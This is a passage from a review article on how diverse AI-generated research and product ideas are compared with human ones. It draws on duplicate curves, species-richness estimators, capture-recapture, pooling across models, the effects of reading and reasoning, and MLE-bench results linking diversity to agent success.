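The difference was much bigger in a second comparison. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new things without losing what it learned before. Of 166 human papers on the subject at major conferences, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 core studies. Three-quarters of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, but only 11% of the agent studies did. Most of the agent studies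 diagnosed a problem without proposing a fix.

The conference papers had an advantage because reviewers had selected them partly for being new and successful, and nobody had filtered the agent studies in the same way. The preprints are a fairer comparison, and they scored only slightly higher than the agent studies on novelty. Si and colleagues found the reverse in 2024, when AI ideas scored 0.80 points higher. The two studies differ too much to show a trend, since Si and colleagues had human experts judge short proposals and the other study had language models judge finished papers.

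Maier provides good evidence about how new the agents' work was but only indirect evidence about how varied it was, because it reports no diversity score for either group. The agents may have introduced few new concepts and still studied a wide range of questions, or the reverse. One subject accounts for 125 of the 936 studies, which suggests some crowding, but people had chosen the topics, and human researchers also crowd into popular subjects.

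### One source or many

These four studies all compare "AI" with "people", but the two sides differ in each case by more than that.

| Study | Source of the AI ideas | Source of the human ideas | What the two sides shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | One agent using one model | 49 researchers | A topic and a template |
| Tang and Yang | Five frameworks and five models | Many research teams | A research area |
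| Bao and colleagues | 26 models | One team for each puzzle | The puzzle and its background |
| *A Society of AI Scientists*, as Maier describes it | 936 agents in 35 laboratories | Authors of preprints and conference papers | A broad subject |

In a collection of human papers, almost every paper usually comes from a different source, while a collection of AI ideas may come from a single model run thousands of times. Comparing the two collections therefore compares one model with a research community rather than with an individual researcher. None of the four studies measured how varied one person's ideas are, and many scientists spend their careers on variations of a few questions.

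In Tang and Yang's data, mixing AI ideas from different frameworks closes about 40% of the diversity gap with human papers. The 0.554 for AI ideas is the average distance within collections that each came from one framework. Pairing ideas from two different frameworks in the same area raised the average to 0.572, which closes 0.018 of the 0.045 gap. Pairing ideas from two different models gave 0.570. The average distance to the centre of an area was 0.326 for single frameworks, 0.340 for all the AI ideas together and 0.362 for human papers, so pooling closes 39% of the gap on that measure.

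This was a mild form of mixing, because the frameworks used the same models and seed papers. The AI ideas were still closer together than the human ones afterward, but the result suggests that a good part of the apparent difference arises because the AI ideas come from fewer sources.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A scientist who wants help brainstorming should care whether a model's ideas are more varied than her own or her colleagues'. A funder or laboratory that might replace many independent teams with copies of one model should compare the copies with all of those teams. In that comparison, the lack of independent sources is a real disadvantage, not a flaw in the measurement.

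### Shared inputs

Ideas that start from the same material tend to resemble each other, whoever writes them. In Tang and Yang's study, the four open-weight models together generated up to 20 ideas from each set of five papers. Each framework also used the same instructions for all its ideas. AI Scientist's instructions, for instance, were to propose work that an academic laboratory could afford and a top conference would publish. The human papers followed no common brief, and some came from researchers with access to equipment such as a particle accelerator.

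Even a very short instruction can influence the kind of research an AI does. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses its own question, carries out the research and writes a finished paper. In development runs, the kind of research it did changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area. The project produced only five papers, so this is an observation, not a measured effect. If a laboratory gives the same two sentences to a thousand agents, some of the similarity in their research comes from that shared instruction.

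In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, adding random personas to the prompt made GPT-4o's product ideas almost as diverse as the students'. Personas may not help as much with research ideas, because inventing a useful experiment takes more specialised knowledge than inventing a product for students.

Maier reports that crowding also appeared in controlled trials within the 936-agent study, where agents that could see each other's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring. Human scientists also follow successful colleagues, but they learn of results more slowly and often can't switch projects right away, which may keep more lines of work alive.

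### The type of model

The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models is the clearest sign that "AI ideas" is too broad a category. Testing only the non-reasoning models in Bao and colleagues' panel would have suggested that AI hypotheses are nearly interchangeable, but the reasoning models' hypotheses varied much more.

It is less clear that reasoning itself is responsible. Bao and colleagues compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same one, so the reasoning and non-reasoning models may also differ in age, training and general ability. Four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI. Chen, Zhao and Cohan did switch reasoning on in two models, and found that this moved the distribution of the models' ideas over the taxonomy further from the human one. Both results can be true, because a model that reasons might propose more varied hypotheses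 about each puzzle while relying even more on a kind of research move it already uses often, such as joining two literatures.

More capable models aren't necessarily more diverse, either. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in Tang and Yang's study and the only one whose ideas were close to human papers cited as often as the follow-up work. Its ideas were also the closest to each other and to the seed papers. The average distance between its ideas was 0.518, against 0.585 for the human papers in the same sample. This gap of 0.067 is larger than for any of the four smaller models, though the sample covered only one year. A model that is better at identifying a promising direction may choose it more often, which would make its individual ideas better but the set narrower.

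## Do more ideas, more models or different reading fill the gaps?

Generating more AI ideas costs almost nothing, but Si and colleagues found in 2024 that it broadens a narrow set only up to a point. Their agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing, and only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were not near-copies of an earlier idea.

### The duplicate curve

Si and colleagues looked for near-copies by embedding every idea with a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and comparing it with all earlier ideas on the same topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. As the agent generated more ideas, the share of non-duplicates in each new batch fell and the total number of non-duplicates levelled off.

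The agent repeated itself even though each request included the titles of all its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them, and ten papers chosen at random from the most relevant ones it had found. But every request also included worked examples in the same format, and every idea had to be a prompting method for one topic, such as reducing factual errors. A narrow brief and a shared format both make ideas more similar, so the number of distinct ideas would probably level off later with a broader brief.

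The level also depends on the duplicate rule, because each new idea is compared with all the earlier ones. Suppose any two of the agent's ideas have a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of other pairs. The 11th idea then has about a 5% chance of matching at least one of the ten before it, and the 1,001st has about a 99% chance of matching at least one of the thousand before it. The running total of non-duplicates levels off at about 200. With a stricter threshold that only 1 pair in 2,000 exceeds, the same 4,000 ideas would include about 1,730 non-duplicates. The curve therefore shows that the agent's ideas often resemble each other, but 200 isn't a count of everything it could think of.

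*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) used the same threshold with a different embedding model. A travel sewing kit and a clothing repair kit counted as one idea, with a similarity of 0.82. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion counted as two because their similarity was only 0.74, although the researchers describe them as almost identical.

No published study seems to have repeated the 4,000-idea curve with a recent model. The closest follow-up, *Nova* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), used the same embedding model and threshold to test a system that plans its own reading. The system writes initial ideas, identifies what knowledge would improve each one, searches for papers and writes new ideas from what it finds. After three rounds, it had produced 3.4 times as many unique and novel ideas as it did without this planning. However, each round also triples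 the number of ideas, and the system finally sorts 405 of them into 100 clusters and develops only the idea at the centre of each. This clustering removes near-copies, so the planned reading may not explain the whole increase.

Choosing well from a large pool helps but may not be enough. In tests reported in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), generating and ranking ideas produced no strong non-duplicates. The system also had to rewrite the ideas, and rewriting four dissimilar candidates was often more useful than rewriting four similar ones.

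### Estimating how many ideas remain

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common species provide almost no information about that number. Most estimators therefore rely on the species seen only once or twice.

The same formulas work for ideas. Let n be the number of ideas generated and S the number of distinct ones. Let f₁ be the number of distinct ideas that appeared exactly once, and f₂ the number that appeared exactly twice.

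chance that the next idea is new (Good-Turing) = f₁ ÷ n

estimated total number of distinct ideas (Chao1) = S + f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

The Good-Turing formula uses f₁ ÷ n to estimate the chance that the model's next idea will be new. If a researcher removes one of the n ideas at random, the chance that it has no copy among the rest is exactly f₁ ÷ n. The next idea is compared with n ideas instead of n − 1, so its chance of having no copy is nearly the same.

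Suppose a model writes 4,000 ideas, of which 200 are distinct. Forty of these appear once and 20 appear twice. The chance that the next idea is new is 40 ÷ 4,000, or 1%. Chao1 adds 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40 missing ideas, for a total of 240.

These two results also give an estimate of how many new ideas further sampling would find. If the 40 missing ideas share the 1% equally, each has a 0.025% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Another 4,000 attempts would find about 25 of them, or one new idea per 160 attempts. A lab in this position should probably change the prompt rather than keep sampling.

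The total of 240 is a minimum. *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes the Chao formula as a lower bound on the number of missing species, since many very rare ones could remain unseen. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes another estimator, which divides S by (1 − f₁/n). It gives only 202 for the same counts because it in effect treats all ideas as equally likely.

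Mistakes in identifying duplicates can change the estimate a lot. In biology, DNA sequencing errors create false species that appear only once. The same can happen with ideas when the embedding model fails to match a paraphrase to the original. If this happened to 20 of the 4,000 ideas, the sample would appear to contain 220 distinct ideas, 60 of them appearing once. The estimated total would rise from 240 to 310, and the estimated chance that the next idea is new would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

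The formulas also assume that every idea is a random draw from the same source. Si and colleagues broke this assumption by listing the earlier ideas in their prompt and asking for something different.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what one model would produce under one prompt. The counts would look the same whether the field held 300 worthwhile ideas or 300,000. If the next idea has a 1% chance of being new, the model has nearly run out of ideas under that prompt, but it could still be missing most of the field, including ideas it would never produce.

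More sampling is still useful for checking whether a gap is real. If a model proposes a research agenda 1% of the time, that agenda will be missing from 37% of samples of 100 proposals but from almost no samples of 1,000. Small samples also make a model look less varied than it is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that the entropy of a few of a model's answers, grouped by meaning, can be lower than the entropy of all the answers it might give.

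Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version of Good-Turing to language models. In one test, they asked each of nine models 1,000 times, in separate requests, to name a possible application of language models, then grouped the answers by embedding distance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 distinct answers out of an estimated total of 3,013, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 17 out of an estimated 48. Most of the models gave about 23% of their estimated total.

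Those totals are much less certain than the observed counts. In a separate test on names of mathematical theorems, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted quite accurately how many new theorems it contained. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, whereas the totals are estimates for 100 times as many further requests. The agreement on 23% may also come partly from the formula. With the smallest cutoff they considered, each answer seen once adds 5.8 to the estimate for any model, so models whose answers mostly appear only once will get similar percentages.

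A model's total also depends on how it is prompted and sampled. In the theorem test, both the observed and estimated totals rose when Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions, asked for 20 theorems at a time instead of ten, or sampled the model's words more randomly.

### Capture-recapture

A related method comes from counting fish. Someone catches a fish, marks it and returns it to the lake, and the more often marked fish turn up again, the smaller the population must be. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used this method on 1,368 ideas from students, well before language models could write any. If T ideas are equally likely, the number of distinct ideas u among N attempts is about

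u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

A researcher who knows N and u can solve this for T. One of the five sets contained 290 ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. Two ideas counted as duplicates if at least 70% of the human raters who saw the pair judged them identical or nearly identical, which left 271 distinct ideas. The estimate of T was 2,115, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333.

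That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about what counts as the same idea. When only half the raters had to agree, the number of distinct ideas fell from 271 to 252. This small change cuts T roughly in half, to about 1,000.

Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas more loosely, by shared need and by broad category, and repeated the estimate. This time they allowed some ideas to be more common than others, which raised the estimated number of distinct ideas slightly.

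| What counts as a repeat | Found among 290 ideas | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same idea | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| The same specific need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| The same broad category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

The students had therefore found most of the categories they were likely to find, but only a small share of the ideas. Collecting more ideas from the same students would mainly add to categories they had already found.

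Meincke and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, with the same kind of product and price limit. They generated about 1,200 ideas in a session and repeated this five times. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, which gave an estimated total of about 3,700. A second prompt told the model to list short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then write them up. This lowered repeats to 11.7% and raised the estimated total to about 4,700. The second prompt's ideas were also less similar to one another at first, but this difference had largely disappeared by around 750 ideas.

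The figure for GPT-4's product ideas is higher than the one for a class of students, but the two are not directly comparable because the studies identified repeats differently. The cosine threshold used for GPT-4 missed repeats like the two seat cushions. GPT-4 could also see its earlier ideas and avoid them, while the students worked independently.

The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is also false for GPT-4. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from different prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times. If the model had chosen evenly among 3,700 ideas, each would have appeared about 0.3 times on average.

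Both teams qualify what T means. Kornish and Ulrich point out that estimates of T would be very different depending on whether schoolchildren, engineers or surgeons were asked for ideas about surgical instruments. Meincke and colleagues say they can estimate only how many unique ideas a particular technique would find, not how many exist.

### Whether a larger pool reaches human ideas

Estimates of how many ideas remain don't show whether new ones are close to ideas people have already had. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by measuring how close a growing pool of GPT-4o product ideas came to 200 human ideas. They started with 100 AI ideas and added more at random, in steps, up to 1,000.

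| AI ideas in the pool | Average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea | Distance for the hardest human idea to match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

Coverage improved throughout, with no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with the duplicate curve, because a pool can keep getting slightly closer to human ideas even when most additions are near-copies. This test also used a much broader brief and a smaller pool than the one behind the duplicate curve.

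Even with 1,000 AI ideas to choose from, the nearest match to a typical human idea is probably a different product. The average distance to the nearest match is 0.478, which is a cosine similarity of 0.522. In the examples from Meincke and colleagues, who also used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a wristband that charges a phone and an expandable storage belt have a similarity of 0.55. The remaining distance is therefore large, although Terwiesch and colleagues describe the larger pool as approaching human-level coverage.

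Increasing the pool tenfold reduced the average distance by 0.068. If every further tenfold increase did the same, the average would not reach the duplicate threshold of 0.2 until the pool held more than 10 million ideas. This is a crude extrapolation from one experiment, but it suggests that generating more ideas is, by itself, a slow way to reproduce the ideas people had.

The hardest human idea to match became only 0.051 closer, and Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that some regions may stay difficult for the model at any scale. That figure depends on a single idea, which could just be unusual. In an earlier comparison with GPT-4, human ideas far from any AI idea attracted less interest from potential buyers. The same may not be true of research, where an idea's value can't be judged by asking customers.

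Making ideas stranger didn't fill the regions where human ideas lie either. The researchers gave GPT-4o increasingly eccentric personas, ranging from business students to Martians. Its ideas moved further from the human ones but still formed clusters, in areas that few people had explored. When another agent repeatedly made each idea bolder, diversity fell to 0.575, compared with 0.679 for a plain request, partly because many of the products became scented.

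### More models

If one model keeps producing similar ideas, a second model might produce different ones. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed equal numbers of product ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The mixture had an average cosine distance of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.773 for human ideas.

However, most of that diversity was already available from single models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, and Gemini and DeepSeek R1 both scored 0.752. Pooling was a big improvement only over Claude, which scored 0.682. In practice, pooling is useful mainly because it protects a lab from unknowingly choosing a model with a narrow range of ideas. One of the models tested, o3-mini, scored just 0.495 and repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

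The gain was also modest for research hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and proposed ten hypotheses to extend each paper. The researchers calculated the Vendi score, or effective number of distinct hypotheses, for sets of ten about the same paper.

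| Source of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one raised the score by 24% in materials science and 19% in biology. The gain was so small because hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as hypotheses from the same model. Average similarity was 0.64 between companies and 0.72 within a model in materials science, and 0.69 and 0.76 in biology. The open-weight models converged as much as the others.

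Ten hypotheses about one paper share its subject and vocabulary, which keeps the score far below ten even if each would need a different experiment, so these scores aren't literal counts of distinct hypotheses. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether hypotheses from ten scientists reading the same paper would score much higher than 3.6.

Still, changing the paper made a much bigger difference than changing the model. The gain from using ten models was about a fifth of the gain from using different papers in materials science, and about a tenth in biology. Some of this is trivial, since hypotheses about different papers will naturally concern different things. A lab exploring one question therefore needs to know whether different reading also produces more varied ideas within a single topic.

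### Different reading

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* tests this directly. For each of 15 machine learning topics, the researchers gave models ten sets of eight recent papers and asked for five ideas from each set. They compared these ideas with 50 that the same model wrote from the topic alone. The main comparison used four open-weight models from 2025.

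They chose the papers in five ways:

- papers most relevant to the topic
- relevant papers with many citations
- papers linked by shared scientific terms and by being cited together
- one core paper and some of its references
- a chain of papers, each building on an earlier one

With all five methods, ideas from a single set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without any reading. But when ideas from all ten sets were pooled, those from the first four methods were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse. Reading a set of papers narrows a model's ideas to the area around those papers, so the sets have to differ for reading to increase diversity.

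The fifth method's chains of papers were much alike, with an average distance of 0.046 between the centres of the sets, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other methods. Its pooled ideas were 0.8% less diverse than those written without reading. To avoid this, a lab could check the distances between its reading lists before generating ideas.

The models also used only a small part of what they read. To measure each paper's influence, the researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions of its own finished text changed, separately for the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers ranked as most influential across the four parts. Two ideas generated from the same eight papers shared the most influential paper for a given part 38.7% to 43.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% if every paper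 were equally likely to rank first.

Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources were also more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70. Varying the sources may not cause the diversity, because a model writing about different things would draw on different papers anyway. Whichever paper came first had 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, even when the papers were shuffled, so changing the order between requests might add some variety at no cost.

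Reading may work partly because it varies the prompts. Random personas, which raised the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas by about 11%, may help for the same reason. The variation has to be relevant, though, since adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt raised diversity by only 1%.

The reading study measured how far apart the ideas were, not whether they reached subjects that other researchers had missed. All five of its methods choose papers by relevance, citations or references, so they are likely to lead to work that is already well connected. Filling a known gap would require papers chosen for that gap, but a neglected subject may have few.

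Reading papers also stopped increasing diversity in newer models. In a repeat of the test with 2026 releases from the same four model families, ideas written without papers were more diverse than before, while ideas written with papers had hardly changed. Averaged over all five methods, reading increased the mean pairwise distance by 0.015 for the 2025 models but reduced it by 0.015 for the 2026 ones. The changes varied by family, with Qwen's ideas becoming more diverse and Nemotron's less. Reading became more useful for quality, because the newer models' scores fell by 0.343 points out of ten without papers but by only about 0.094 with them.

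## Do the scores agree with each other, with people and with research results?

Diversity scores can disagree about whether a change made a set of ideas wider or narrower. In the clearest case, letting models reason more raised diversity in one large study and lowered it in another. There is little evidence on whether people see the differences that embeddings measure. The evidence that diversity improves results comes mostly from machine learning competitions.

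### Does reasoning widen or narrow a set of ideas?

*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* (ICML 2026) studied more than 300,000 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from scientific keywords at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the embedding distance between ideas for the same keyword rose by 13% to 36%. The findings were consistent across three embedding models and two language models that compared the ideas in pairs. Language models' ratings of originality, feasibility and clarity showed no detectable change.

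Chen, Zhao and Cohan got the opposite result with their taxonomy when they switched reasoning on in two models.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B: off | Qwen3-8B: on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging as the reason | 49.7% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.1% |
| Synthesis as the method | 38.7% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| Entropy of reasons | 0.658 | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.620 |
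| Entropy of methods | 0.734 | 0.649 | 0.845 | 0.823 |
| Distance from people, reasons | 0.382 | 0.590 | 0.400 | 0.470 |
| Distance from people, methods | 0.368 | 0.472 | 0.246 | 0.291 |

For Qwen, the fall in the entropy of reasons is equivalent to a drop from 3.6 equally common reasons to 2.5. But its individual ideas improved slightly. The LLM labeller marked 11.0% of them as superficial combinations of earlier work, down from 20.6%, and found their wording less generic. Reasoning seems to have made Qwen more likely to combine papers and better at doing so.

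### What could explain the disagreement?

Both results may be right, because the scores measure different things. Suppose a model proposes ten studies on preventing falls, each connecting the problem to a different field, such as sleep medicine, robotics or town planning. Their embeddings would be far apart, but all ten would count as bridging, so the entropy of reasons would be zero. A model that reasons for longer might find more distant fields to connect, which would increase the distance between embeddings and lower the entropy.

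The studies also differ in which ideas they compare. The ICML researchers compared ideas that a model wrote for the same keyword. Chen, Zhao and Cohan took one idea from each of 11,683 reading lists and examined the whole collection. A model could do better on the first comparison and worse on the second.

The starting material may matter too. A keyword leaves a model free to choose a problem, while a list of related papers encourages it to connect them, and more reasoning could strengthen that tendency. Finally, the ICML study used three leading commercial models and varied how much they reasoned, while the taxonomy study used two open-weight models and switched reasoning on or off.

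Two other studies help narrow this down. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, the researchers switched reasoning on in four open-weight models from 2026, keeping the topics, papers and prompts the same. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports scores on SciAidanBench, a test of scientific creativity, including scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning.

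| Study | Starting material | Change in reasoning | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ICML study | Keywords | Low to high | Embedding distance | Up 13–36% |
| Chen, Zhao and Cohan | Lists of related papers | Off to on | Entropy of reasons | Down 9% and 27% |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | A topic, usually with eight papers | Off to on | Embedding distance | Down 3% on average |
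| *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* | Scientific questions | Off to on | SciAidanBench score | Up from about 18 to 31–35 |

The choice between embeddings and a taxonomy can't be the whole explanation, because the study in the third row used embedding distance, as the ICML study did, but its average fell from 0.424 to 0.413. The starting material, the models or the amount of reasoning must also matter.

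The model makes some difference, because diversity fell for Qwen, GLM and Nemotron but rose for Gemma under the same conditions. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses, and the Claude comparison adds a test missing from that finding by using the same base model with and without reasoning.

The effect of more reasoning is less clear. On SciAidanBench, OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high. In the ICML study, however, extra effort increased diversity.

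None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the starting material from that of the models. A better test would have the same models write ideas from keywords and from reading lists, at several levels of effort, and score every idea both ways. An easier first step would be to sort the existing ICML ideas into Chen, Zhao and Cohan's categories. If bridging became more common as embedding distance rose, both results could be right.

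Taxonomy and embedding scores do agree on some questions. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also embedded the ideas that Qwen, DeepSeek and people had developed from the same papers. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.78 between DeepSeek's and people's, and 0.72 between Qwen's and people's. The models' ideas were therefore closer to each other than to people's, as they were under the taxonomy.

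### Do people see the same differences?

Cox and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of embedding scores with human judgement in a 2021 experiment, which used short messages encouraging exercise rather than research ideas. They asked 250 crowd workers to write five messages each. Some workers saw no prompt, some saw random phrases for inspiration, and some saw "directed" phrases, which an algorithm had chosen to be far apart in embedding space.

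Cox and colleagues first scored the messages with several embedding formulas, which disagreed with each other. A factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, found two main groups. The researchers called one group dispersion, which included mean pairwise distance, and the other evenness, which included nearest-neighbour distance and the average link in a minimum spanning tree. Mean pairwise distance had a loading (a measure of how closely a score follows a group) of 0.99 on dispersion but only 0.16 on evenness. A study that reports only mean pairwise distance could therefore miss a change in how much the ideas repeat each other.

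Other crowd workers then judged messages from three of the conditions: no phrase, one random phrase and one directed phrase. They rated how different the two messages were in each of 600 pairs, and ranked groups of five messages by repetitiveness. One of the researchers sorted the messages into 239 categories.

People found the messages from directed phrases the most different and the least repetitive, and these messages also covered more categories. Both results agree with the evenness scores. For random phrases, the methods gave different results. Compared with using no phrase, dispersion was lower, people saw no difference, and sorting the messages into categories mostly showed more variety.

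This is encouraging for large differences, but it only compares averages across conditions, so it doesn't show whether embeddings and people would agree about two particular messages. Some of the distances look sensible. Two messages about exercise releasing endorphins were 0.171 apart, and one of them was 0.301 from a message about stress and 0.509 from one about obesity. But these are easier to compare than proposals on the same subject that would need different experiments, and there seems to be no published correlation between embedding distance and human judgements of similarity for research ideas.

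The closest available correlations are for quality and novelty. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three PhD students and a language model rated 20 ideas about language processing.

| Rating | Average correlation between two people | Correlation between the model and the people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.501 | 0.307 |
| Novelty compared with the papers supplied | 0.420 | 0.680 |
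| Novelty compared with the wider literature | 0.143 | 0.504 |

The novelty figure is higher in the second column partly because averaging three people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks, so the difference doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. All the figures are rough because there were only 20 ideas. Still, a correlation of 0.143 means that the students hardly agreed about which ideas were new to the field. If specialists disagree as much about which ideas are alike, no embedding score could match them all.

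People also disagree about whether two ideas are similar, though this may be easier to judge because both ideas are on the page. Because of this disagreement, Kornish and Ulrich's estimates depended heavily on how many raters had to call two ideas the same.

Language models also disagree with each other. In the same study, three models rated the quality of 900 ideas on the same scale. Their agreement was only 0.196, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.549 after adjusting for some models rating more harshly than others. The ICML finding that quality didn't change rests on language models' ratings, and ratings this noisy could hide a modest decline.

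A direct test would take fairly little effort. Specialists could read pairs of proposals with a wide range of embedding distances and judge whether one experiment would answer both. Researchers could then use those judgments to set a duplicate threshold instead of borrowing 0.80 from another study.

### Does diversity lead to better results?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) provides the main evidence. It analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the competition website Kaggle. In each task, an agent trains a machine learning model to make predictions, such as whether a comment is abusive. The agent's score determines whether it would have won a medal against the original human competitors.

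Each agent combined one of six language models with software that organised the search for a solution. It began a task by drafting up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which type of machine learning model each draft planned to use, such as a decision tree or a transformer. They computed the Shannon entropy of those types for each agent across all tasks.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. Entropy also correlated with the agents' average scores (0.72) and with their percentile among human competitors (0.66). But an agent could score high on entropy by choosing a different type for every task, even if it never varied its drafts within a task. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also counted the types among the first five drafts for each task. The three most successful language models averaged 3.5 types, and the other three averaged 2.8.

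That comparison also shows that model strength could explain the correlation. The agents formed two clusters, and those built on stronger language models were both more varied and more successful. Their variety may have helped them succeed, or they may have known more techniques and written better code.

### What happened when agents had to repeat themselves

To test for cause and effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran an experiment on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek R1 as the language model and ten runs per task. The normal agents had three features that encouraged variety: they could see their earlier drafts, their instructions asked for different solutions, and they had to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones. For the low-diversity agents, the researchers removed the last two features and told them to write ideas similar to their earlier drafts.

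The change worked, as the low-diversity agents used no more than two types of model in 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the normal agents. The table shows the results for two versions of the search software. The "greedy" version always builds on the best solution so far, and the "tree search" version explores more widely.

| Result | Greedy: normal | Greedy: low diversity | Tree search: normal | Tree search: low diversity |
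|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that won a medal | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Tasks with a valid submission | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Percentile among human competitors | 64 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 and 8.4 percentage points, or 15% and 18% of its original level. Two competitions about converting written text into its spoken form accounted for about half of the fall. In these, the low-diversity agents kept trying to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

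Diversity therefore helped largely by protecting against plans that the agents couldn't carry out. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at coding. They suggest that diversity might then matter more for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment couldn't test this.

Another of their results suggests that encouraging diversity may help less than the main experiment implies. In a test of sampling temperature (how randomly a language model chooses its words), they removed all three features from the greedy agent but did not ask it for similar ideas. At the recommended temperature, it won medals in 45% of attempts, about as often as the normal agent. The harm in the main experiment may therefore have come from asking agents for similar ideas rather than from no longer encouraging them to vary their ideas. Changing the temperature from 0.05 to 2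 barely affected the medal rate either.

Other benchmarks give mixed results. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that, with the same language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better. When the same agent ran on different language models, diversity was not decisive, which supports the concern about the two clusters. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) found that giving agents extra ideas from people or from another AI system did not consistently improve their results on machine learning research problems. In the study of ten alignment failures by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, teams with a broader range of methods did not improve more than the others.

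Competitions also differ from open research in ways that probably affect the value of diversity. A competition sets the question, so the agents vary only their methods. They learn within hours how well each idea works, and one good result makes up for four failures. A laboratory may wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking, and it can't afford to try everything. Diversity could therefore be more valuable in open research, because early judgements about what will work are unreliable, or less valuable, because each failed project costs much more. Many of the competitions are also old, and the agents won hardly any medals in those held after 2022.

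### When diversity becomes the goal

A laboratory that chooses prompts or models by their diversity scores will find ways to raise those scores. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) presents an easy one, a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. The reasoning is that people who rate answers during a model's training tend to prefer typical ones, so the model learns to give the most typical answer when asked for a single answer. Asking for several should bring back more of the variety it learned from its original training text. The standard prompt asks for five answers, and in creative writing it raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*.

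When the ICML researchers tried the method on research ideas at low reasoning effort, it matched or beat the embedding diversity of the ordinary prompt at high effort. It also used 80% to 100% fewer reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces as it reasons) per idea. Language models' quality ratings showed no detectable decline. Some of the gain may come from writing several ideas together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4o's product ideas were much less diverse when it wrote each one in a fresh session.

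Changing the prompt and changing the reasoning effort gave similar scores, but the ICML researchers could tell the two sets of ideas apart using each idea's nearest neighbours in embedding space. The two methods therefore lead to somewhat different parts of the research space, or at least to different ways of writing about it. A laboratory that switched to the cheaper method because the scores matched could lose some ideas and gain others without noticing.

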